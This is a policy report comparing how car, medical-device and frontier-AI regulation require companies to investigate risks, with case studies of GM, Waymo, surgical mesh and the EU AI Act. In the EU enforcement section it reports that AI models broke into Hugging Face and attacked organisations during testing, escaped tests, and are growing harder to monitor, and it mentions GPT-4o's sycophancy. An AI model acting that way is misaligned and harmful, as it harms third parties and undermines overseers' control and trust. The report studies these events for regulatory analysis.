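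NHTSA can also open its own investigation and demand documents and answers. It aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and a fuller engineering analysis within 18. It can then order a recall, which the company can fight in court, but companies nearly always agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. A company that reports a defect late faces a civil fine. In 2015, Congress raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from $35 million to $105 million, and it now rises with inflation.

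| Step | What the company must do | Must it search? |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Take reasonable care to confirm that the car meets each standard | Yes, but only for dangers covered by a standard |
| Early warning data | Report claims, complaints and similar records | No, it reports what it already has |
| Defect notice | Notify NHTSA within five working days of its decision | Not expressly, though it may not refuse to draw a conclusion |
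| NHTSA investigation | Answer questions and hand over documents | Only as far as NHTSA's questions require |
| Recall | Tell owners and fix the defect free of charge | No, though it must find a remedy that works |

### The GM ignition switch

In 2002 a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that he knew turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. If a driver's knee bumped the key, or a heavy key ring pulled on it, the switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then shut off, and the driver lost power steering and airbag protection.

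GM did not recall the cars until 2014. Its board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) traced the delay through years of meetings. GM engineers knew before the Chevrolet Cobalt went on sale in 2004 that it could stall in this way. They opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it in March 2005 after finding no fix that made an "acceptable business case". In December 2005 GM told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

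The engineers classed the problem as "customer convenience" because they reasoned that a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car. They did not realize that the airbags would not work with the switch out of position. Valukas concluded that this label did lasting damage, because GM weighed the cost of fixing an inconvenience, whereas cost would not have mattered for a safety defect. The engineers considered cost without thinking that safety was at stake, which explains how GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, could say there was no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost, as Automotive World reported.

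The nonprofit Center for Auto Safety rejected this explanation. It said in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that manufacturers had already carried out more than 300 safety recalls over stalling, and that GM had lost a court case on the subject. On that view, GM knew enough to recall the Cobalt without discovering the connection with the airbags.

GM also missed several chances to find the defect. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that a product safety team tried to reproduce the problem drivers complained about by driving around a company parking lot. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash concluded that the key had probably slipped and the airbags had failed as a result. GM's legal department had the trooper's report in its files that year, but nobody acted on it. Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at important safety meetings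 because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

DeGiorgio had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without giving it a new part number, so when GM investigators later studied crashes in which airbags had not opened, they could not understand why newer cars seemed unaffected. Brooke Melton, a nurse, had died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010. Her parents sued, and an engineer hired by their lawyer compared an original switch with a replacement and discovered the change. GM learned of his finding in April 2013 but took another nine months to decide on a recall.

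The Meltons' lawyer had a reason to pay for the comparison and the power to question DeGiorgio under oath. A lawsuit can therefore lead to an investigation that the manufacturer failed to carry out, and help start a recall. This is unreliable because somebody must be hurt first and the parties may settle quietly. GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013, months before it told the public about the defect.

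NHTSA missed the connection too. In 2007 one of its division heads proposed investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt, but a review panel saw no clear trend. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) argued that GM's early warning reports had shown deaths caused by the switch as early as 2004. It also counted 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported on the recalled cars through 2013. That total includes claims regardless of what caused the crash, which suggests why NHTSA could learn of deaths from the reports without learning that the ignition key had turned.

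GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million over this switch. By June 2014 it had linked the defect to at least 13 deaths. A compensation fund paid for by GM and run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg later accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The fund considered a wider range of crashes than GM had counted, and it ignored driver carelessness.

In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle federal criminal charges of concealing the defect from NHTSA and of wire fraud. It admitted failing to disclose a known safety defect from the spring of 2012 until February 2014. NHTSA had already fined it $35 million, the most then allowed. These penalties punished GM mainly for what it hid after it understood the danger. For about seven years before that, GM had failed to work out how a stall affected the airbags. Prosecutors had little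 to charge for those years because the law was built on reporting.

### Crash reports from automated cars

To learn about automated cars more quickly, NHTSA has had a standing order since 2021 that requires companies to report crashes if an automated driving system or certain driver-assistance systems were operating shortly beforehand. NHTSA says its timely information about crashes was previously limited and varied from one manufacturer to another.

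A revision that took effect on June 16, 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer required them to report some minor ones. NHTSA's chief counsel said companies would "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The four extra days matter little when an investigation takes months, but they could matter if a faulty update were spreading through a fleet.

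Two other limits are more serious. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes but not how many miles their cars drive. NHTSA therefore cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The order also does not require a report when a car does something dangerous without hitting anything. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to fix several problems of this kind.

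### Waymo's recalls

Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it expands (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars still began passing stopped school buses in September 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a new software release. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it misidentified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and those cars drove on.

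Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, and its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17. On December 2, two weeks after every car had the fix, its safety board decided to conduct a recall. NHTSA published Waymo's statement that no collisions had occurred, along with a count of 12 traffic citations.

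The fix may not have worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that school officials had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. Citations miss any violation that no one witnesses or records.

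On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive that same day, and four days later it decided to issue a recall, although it had not yet developed a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, decided on June 8 to issue a recall, and resumed freeway trips on June 25 with new software. The five-day reporting deadline started with the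 June 8 decision, seven weeks after Waymo's field safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents.

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Waymo updated its software on November 6 and that three cars drove into another coned-off construction area a few days later. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the department called the driverless freeway trips an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited another car that had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year.

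Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no remedy. The other followed a collision that happened after a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer because something blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished fixing the second problem on November 6.

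California could act within days because, unlike the federal government, it requires a permit for driverless operation. It could restrict the permit until Waymo showed it had corrected the problem. NHTSA, by contrast, aims to finish an inquiry into a failed remedy within eight months.

### What the fleet revealed

Waymo's overall record is still very good. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. That is an 82 percent reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. The insurers' institute independently found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Results varied by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more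 in Austin, where the sample was small.

Cars can have a low average crash rate and still pose a specific danger that nobody has measured. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the fall, so those incidents would not raise its injury-crash count, no matter how close the cars came to construction workers. An earlier version of Waymo's analysis also used human crash rates on surface streets, which would be of little use for judging safety on freeways. To find these dangers, somebody had to count the cars that passed a bus or entered a closed lane, whether or not anyone was hurt.

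Testing before release had missed rare road layouts and the way a new feature would interact with an older one. The school-bus problem resembles the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in which several changes that each looked beneficial on their own seem to have combined badly. Fleet monitoring found the school-bus problem quickly in part because Waymo already counted how often its cars passed stopped school buses.

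Waymo also owned every affected car, so it knew which software each one was running and did not have to trace any owners. A developer that hosts its own model has the same advantage. But quick updates can lead a company to stop investigating after the first plausible fix. The same kind of failure returned after Waymo's construction-zone update, and apparently after its school-bus update. A recall rule for AI models should therefore require the developer to keep measuring a fault after it believes the fault is fixed.

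## How does medical device law match testing to risk?

Medical devices fall between new drugs, which the FDA must approve before sale, and new cars, which NHTSA does not approve. The FDA studies the riskiest devices closely, clears many others by comparing them with devices already on sale, and relies on manufacturers to report problems later.

Congress created this system in 1976, largely because of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that about 2.2 million American women used between 1970 and 1974. By mid-1975, 16 deaths had been linked to it, according to a congressional report cited in the US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008).

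### Three classes and two routes to market

The 1976 law sorts devices by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages and examination gloves, need only follow general rules like those on labeling. For Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs and surgical drapes, the FDA can add performance standards or surveillance after sale. Class III includes replacement heart valves and parts of pacemakers.

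A new Class III device generally needs premarket approval. The manufacturer submits an application with every safety study it knows of or reasonably should know of. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application and approves the device only if the evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

Most devices that need FDA review take an easier route called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new technology is as safe and effective and raises no different safety questions. The average submission is about 35 pages long, according to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. In 2014 the FDA cleared more than 2,500 devices this way and gave premarket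 approval to about 25, according to *FDA Ordered Postmarket Studies to Better Understand Safety Issues* (2015), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

### How a risk can pass from one device to the next

Equivalence is useful evidence about the new device if doctors know from long experience that the predicate is safe. But if nobody ever tested the predicate, equivalence shows only that the two devices probably share unmeasured risks. The new device can then serve as the predicate for another.

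This happened with transvaginal mesh, a synthetic net that surgeons implanted through the vagina to treat prolapse, in which pelvic organs drop out of place. In 2017, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced 61 devices back to two ancestors. One was Mersilene, a mesh used for hernias since the 1950s. The other was the ProteGen sling, which the FDA cleared in 1996 and its manufacturer withdrew a few years later. The researchers found no clinical trial evidence in any of the 61 devices' submissions. Among the mesh products later tested in randomized trials, the first trial appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after.

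Manufacturers ran laboratory tests, but according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, FDA guidance from 1999 covered how much force would tear or burst a mesh and not how it held up under repeated strain. No one had tested Mersilene mesh in the pelvic floor, and a strength test could not show how often it would wear through a patient's tissue.

A rule that exempted "equivalent" AI updates from testing would have the same weakness. If a developer compared each update only with the previous version, an untested tendency could carry over from one version to the next, and many small changes could add up to a large change that no single comparison would reveal.

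### What manufacturers must do after sale

A manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

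The federal rule *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* also requires the company to investigate each event and evaluate its cause. Its report must include all information "reasonably known" to the company, including anything it could learn by testing or analyzing the device. A company therefore cannot leave the cause blank because it never looked. This resembles comment m's approach to constructive knowledge, but the duty begins when a problem is reported and applies even if no one sues.

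Reports still have to reach the company first. For drugs, the FDA can search health records through Sentinel, but by 2024 it had only started to build a comparable system for devices (GAO, *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System*, 2024).

The FDA can also order the manufacturer of a Class II or III device to study it, under section 522 of the statute. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program* lists four possible grounds:

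- failure of the device would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences;
- doctors are expected to use it widely in children;
- it is meant to stay in the body for more than a year;
- it supports or sustains life outside a hospital or similar facility.

None of these requires evidence that the device has hurt anyone. The power is therefore broader than the FDA's power over approved drugs, which depends on data pointing to a possible danger. The agency can issue an order as soon as it clears a device, though it generally cannot require a study longer than 36 months unless the manufacturer agrees.

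In practice, the FDA usually waited for signs of trouble before ordering a study. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Postmarket Surveillance Study Orders* (Iwaishi and Iwasaki, 2020) found an average gap of about nine years between a device's first 510(k) clearance and the order to study it. The longest gap was 36 years.

### Mesh: a test or an exit?

The FDA cleared the first mesh designed specifically for prolapse in 2001, and companies developed roughly 100 such products, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. By October 2008 the agency had received more than 1,000 reports of serious side effects from mesh used for prolapse and incontinence, including infection, perforated organs and mesh that eroded through the vaginal wall. It warned doctors and patients that month and issued a stronger warning in July 2011.

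In January 2012 the FDA began ordering studies of prolapse mesh and of mini-slings, a newer type of mesh implant for incontinence. Heneghan and colleagues checked what had become of 119 orders by March 2017:

| What happened | Orders |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer stopped selling the device | 79 |
| The manufacturer dropped the use that the order covered | 26 |
| The manufacturer began a study | 11 |
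| Other, such as a company that had closed | 3 |

Some companies combined their orders, so the last 11 produced only seven studies, with 2,756 participants. None had yet reported results.

In 2016 the FDA moved prolapse mesh into Class III and required manufacturers to apply for premarket approval by July 2018. Three products were still under review in February 2019, when the agency's outside advisers said that, 36 months after surgery, mesh would need to work better than repair with the patient's own tissue and be about as safe. In April 2019 the FDA found the evidence insufficient and ordered Boston Scientific and Coloplast to stop selling the three products. Mesh slings for incontinence stayed on the market.

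The FDA made both companies keep following the women already in their studies. The final results, published in 2021 and 2022, showed that mesh and ordinary repair had similar effectiveness and safety at 36 months. The agency still judged the risks too high for the benefit, because mesh can erode, a problem that repair without mesh cannot cause. The results for mini-slings were more reassuring. In 2024, twelve years after issuing the orders for those devices, the FDA concluded that they performed about as well as traditional slings over three years.

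So the orders led companies to test a few devices and abandon most. Abandoning a device has some value, because no new patient receives a product that its maker will not study. But women who already had one of these devices may carry it for life without the study ever being done. The companies had also collected years of revenue before anyone asked for evidence. Their decision to stop selling the devices doesn't prove that they feared the results, since a trial can cost more than a minor product earns and many of the companies already faced lawsuits.

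The wider record is similar. GAO counted 392 section 522 studies ordered between May 2008 and February 2015, of which manufacturers had completed eight. Another 344 were inactive, but that number overstates the problem because companies had merged 108 of them into other studies. Excluding those, 236 of 284 were inactive, often because the manufacturer had stopped selling the device or changed its use. Iwaishi and Iwasaki found that 15 studies were complete by April 2017, and that one had led the FDA to recommend a label change.

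Studies that the FDA ordered when it approved a device went much better. Of 313 such studies in GAO's sample, 20 percent were complete, 72 percent were under way and only 8 percent were inactive. The comparison isn't exact because the devices were different, but timing probably matters. A company agrees to a study more readily when it is seeking permission to sell a product than when the product is old and has run into problems.

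An AI developer could avoid a study order even more easily than a mesh company could, by retiring the model under study and moving its users to a successor with the same tendencies. This is another reason study orders should carry over to later versions.

### Europe's duty to keep looking

European law does not wait for an order. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, makes every manufacturer run a surveillance system for each device, in proportion to its risk. For riskier devices, a notified body, which is an independent organization that the manufacturer pays, must also check the company's work. Under Articles 83 to 86 and Annexes III and XIV, the manufacturer must:

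1. write a plan for collecting information from complaints, incidents both serious and minor, users' feedback, scientific papers and patient registries;
2. choose indicators and threshold values that will show when it must reassess the device's benefits and risks;
3. gather clinical data on patients who use the device, or justify in writing why it need not;
4. use the findings to update its risk assessment, instructions and design, and correct the device if necessary;
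5. write regular reports, at least yearly for the two highest of Europe's four risk classes and every two years for the next.

The company must also collect public information about similar devices, according to *System and plan* by Fimea, the Finnish regulator. Under this rule, a mesh company could not have ignored the harm from a competitor's mesh. The regular reports must include sales and an estimate of how many people use the device, so a regulator can judge how common a problem is.

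Annex XIV comes closest to a duty to investigate unmeasured risks. It requires clinical follow-up aimed at "identifying previously unknown side-effects" as well as monitoring known ones. Manufacturers must also look for systematic misuse and for uses they did not intend. A similar duty would have required OpenAI to look for the growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and to ask what new risks it brought.

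Manufacturers usually organize this work under ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. They list hazards that could arise from intended use and foreseeable misuse, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They reduce risks they consider unacceptable, preferably by changing the design, and judge whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk. After sale, they must check whether new information reveals a hazard they missed or shows that an earlier estimate is wrong. *Post-market surveillance*, by the British standards and certification company BSI, links the European rules to this last stage.

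If a company cannot estimate the probability of a harm, the standard still requires it to list the possible consequences and take them into account. Under the same rule, an AI developer that could not estimate how often flattery leads to injury would have to record the injuries flattery might cause and consider safeguards.

The weakness of the European approach is that the manufacturer writes its own plan. It can choose narrow indicators, collect data on them faithfully and learn nothing new. The notified body can object, but only if it notices what is missing. Outsiders have had little chance to check. Heneghan and colleagues could not compare Europe's older system with America's because the European approval records were closed.

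### The 2026 amendments

Europe has recently relaxed some of its checks before sale. In July 2026 it expanded the list of implants and other high-risk devices that may not need a new clinical investigation from 12 types to 67, according to the industry association MedTech Europe's *New EU rules make it easier to keep trusted medical devices*. The added devices have long records of use. Their manufacturers must still carry out a clinical evaluation with sufficient data, according to NSF's *European Commission Expands MDR Exemptions for Well-Established Implantable and Class III Devices* (2026). Europe also reduced how often notified bodies must examine the technical files of certain implants.

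A larger revision is before the European Parliament. The consultant Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the Commission's proposal of December 2025 would loosen the classification of some devices and end fixed five-year recertification. The Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that the member states' version would mean fewer independent checks. The association represents companies that sell such checks, but mesh shows why the concern is reasonable, since long use is good evidence of safety only if somebody has recorded what happened to patients.

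### AI devices that change after approval

American rules have long required a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. This works for a catheter but is slow for AI software that the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some future changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan, so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for AI software include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

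Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors in chest scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated version finds at least as many tumors as the old one in a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms. If an update fails this test, the company may not release it under the plan. A later product that uses the software as its predicate is compared with the version cleared before those changes, which limits the gradual drift that occurred with mesh.

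In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to show how well their software works for different groups of patients. It also asks them to describe how they will monitor the software's performance after sale, because accuracy can fall when a hospital buys new equipment or starts treating a different population.

A change control plan works because the software performs a narrow task and the manufacturer can say what a good result is. A frontier model developer could agree to run a fixed set of evaluations before every update. If that set had included sycophancy, OpenAI would have had a result to weigh against its favorable A/B test. But the tests would have missed sycophancy if nobody had thought to include it, so the developer would also need a broader search like the one in Annex XIV.

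### What a company gets in return for approval

In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to open Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery. The label advised against using it in arteries like his, and the doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, alleging among other things that the company had negligently designed and tested the catheter.

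A 1976 federal law forbids states to impose safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which concerned a catheter that the FDA had given premarket approval in 1994, the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the law also bars ordinary negligence and strict liability claims over devices with that approval. Justice Scalia reasoned that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped, while the FDA weighs both. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists negligent testing among the blocked claims. A patient therefore cannot usually argue that the maker of an approved device should have tested it more than the FDA required.

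Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's rules, because such a claim imposes no requirement beyond federal law. Courts disagree about whether failing to report injuries to the agency is enough to support a claim. Companies are also not protected from suits over most devices cleared through 510(k), because the Court held in 1996 that this process examines equivalence, not safety. Women injured by mesh could therefore sue, and more than 100,000 cases over mesh for prolapse and incontinence were under way by late 2017, according to *Transvaginal mesh failure* (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, 2017).

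This trade makes some sense, because a company gains protection from juries only if it submits its device to a demanding review rather than taking the shortcut. Drug companies get no comparable immunity from approval, as *Wyeth v. Levine* showed a year later. But premarket approval also protects a device company against claims over dangers that the FDA never examined. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, quoted a former chief lawyer of the agency who had warned that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify a device's problems. She doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' claims in a law passed to protect them.

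The immunity also gives a company less reason to keep looking for dangers after approval, since a patient hurt by a newly discovered one may have no claim. The regulator then has to make companies keep looking, by enforcing reporting duties and study orders. If a legislature offered AI developers similar protection, it could limit it to risks the regulator had reviewed, and let injured people sue a developer that neglected its duty to investigate afterwards.

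## What must frontier AI developers investigate under laws now in force?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU requires developers to search for risks beyond a fixed list, while the states mainly require large developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them.

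| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Usually more than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Those with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Risks to assess | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Certain kinds of catastrophe | Same as California | Same as California |
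| May it choose its own tests? | Yes, but they must be state of the art | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it look beyond the list? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney General | New state office and Attorney General | Attorney General, and an independent auditor from 2028 |
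| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Article 55 of the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

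The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Its stated purpose is "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", so the law requires developers to search for risks as well as act on known ones.

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that only five to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years.

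Article 55 does not name any particular test. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that it complies in some other adequate way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission (2026).

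### How the Code goes beyond its own list

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, in these steps:

1. It lists the risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider outside research, past incidents and near misses, and what monitoring has revealed about its own and similar models.
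2. It examines the nature and source of each risk, such as whether the risk grows with the number of users.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm.
4. It tests the model for each systemic risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. It goes ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests understated the danger.

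If these rules had covered the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had trouble leaving sycophancy off its first list. The Code includes public mental health among its examples of risks and a tendency to manipulate or deceive among its sources of risk, and OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy. But the company could have dropped it at the third step by arguing that weaker models flatter people too, so the risk was not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could have replied that flattery is more dangerous from a more persuasive model. The developer makes this decision first, but it must describe to the AI Office how it identified its risks.

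The Code also requires "open-ended testing" to find unexpected behavior, but only as part of analyzing a risk that the developer has already identified. A team studying cyberattacks must explore freely within that subject, but the developer does not have to explore subjects it left off its list. Europe's rules on medical devices go further by requiring manufacturers to look for previously unknown side effects of any kind.

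The Code is stricter about the quality of the tests. It treats 20 business days as appropriate for most of them, which would make the one-week evaluation alleged in the *Raine* lawsuit hard to defend. Evaluators must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer must also normally bring in independent evaluators, unless it has searched for qualified ones and found none.

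A developer can skip the independent evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This exception has a similar weakness to the 510(k) route for medical devices, because the reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code existed, even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code. The developer must have no other reasonable grounds to think the older model unsafe, but this condition is easier to meet if nobody has investigated that model. The problem is smaller than it was with surgical mesh, because the developer must still run its own tests on the new model.

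A developer must also repeat the full assessment process before releasing a deliberate change if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the change materially undermines its earlier conclusions. One of the Code's examples is further training that materially alters the model's tendencies. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it might have concluded that no new assessment was necessary.

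### Monitoring and incidents

After release, a signatory must monitor the model for signs that its risks have become unacceptable. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, watching social media and analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy. A signatory must also give outside evaluators free access to its most capable models. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

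The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. A carmaker's five-day period, by contrast, starts only when the company decides that a safety defect exists.

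The developer must then investigate the causes of the incident. It must also check police and media reports, research papers and social media posts for incidents that nobody has reported to it. Under the Code, a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which may make developers less reluctant to file one.

### What the Commission has enforced since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose the fines listed in the table, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says it prefers technical discussions with developers, with its formal powers as a fallback.

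So far, the European Commission has used its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act to request information from selected developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the first reported requests, made in September. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, the access developers gave to outside evaluators, what they did with those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. It did not name the companies.

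In October the European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. During testing over the summer, OpenAI's models had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organizations. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

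Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as replying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents in which a model escapes from a test, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 55 refers to systemic risks from a model's "development", but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a literal reading, a developer would have no Article 55 duties for an unreleased model that escapes, even though many new dangers first appear during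 testing. The exclusion would not apply if the escaped model was already on the market.

Verification is another weakness. Uuk summarizes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, observe that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to check such claims but has not publicly reported using it to test a model.

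### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on frontier models. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" in its analysis.

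SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The case of the hypothetical ChatGPT user who stopped his medication falls outside this definition. So do emotional dependence and most of the harms alleged in the chatbot lawsuits, no matter how many people suffer them in separate incidents.

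California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the Act's official summary. The framework must describe how the developer decides which capabilities would be dangerous, tests for them, uses outside evaluators, and handles the risks of using a model inside the company, and the developer must then comply with it.

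Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists three other main requirements of SB 53. A developer must publish a report before making a new model available, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. A large developer's published report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

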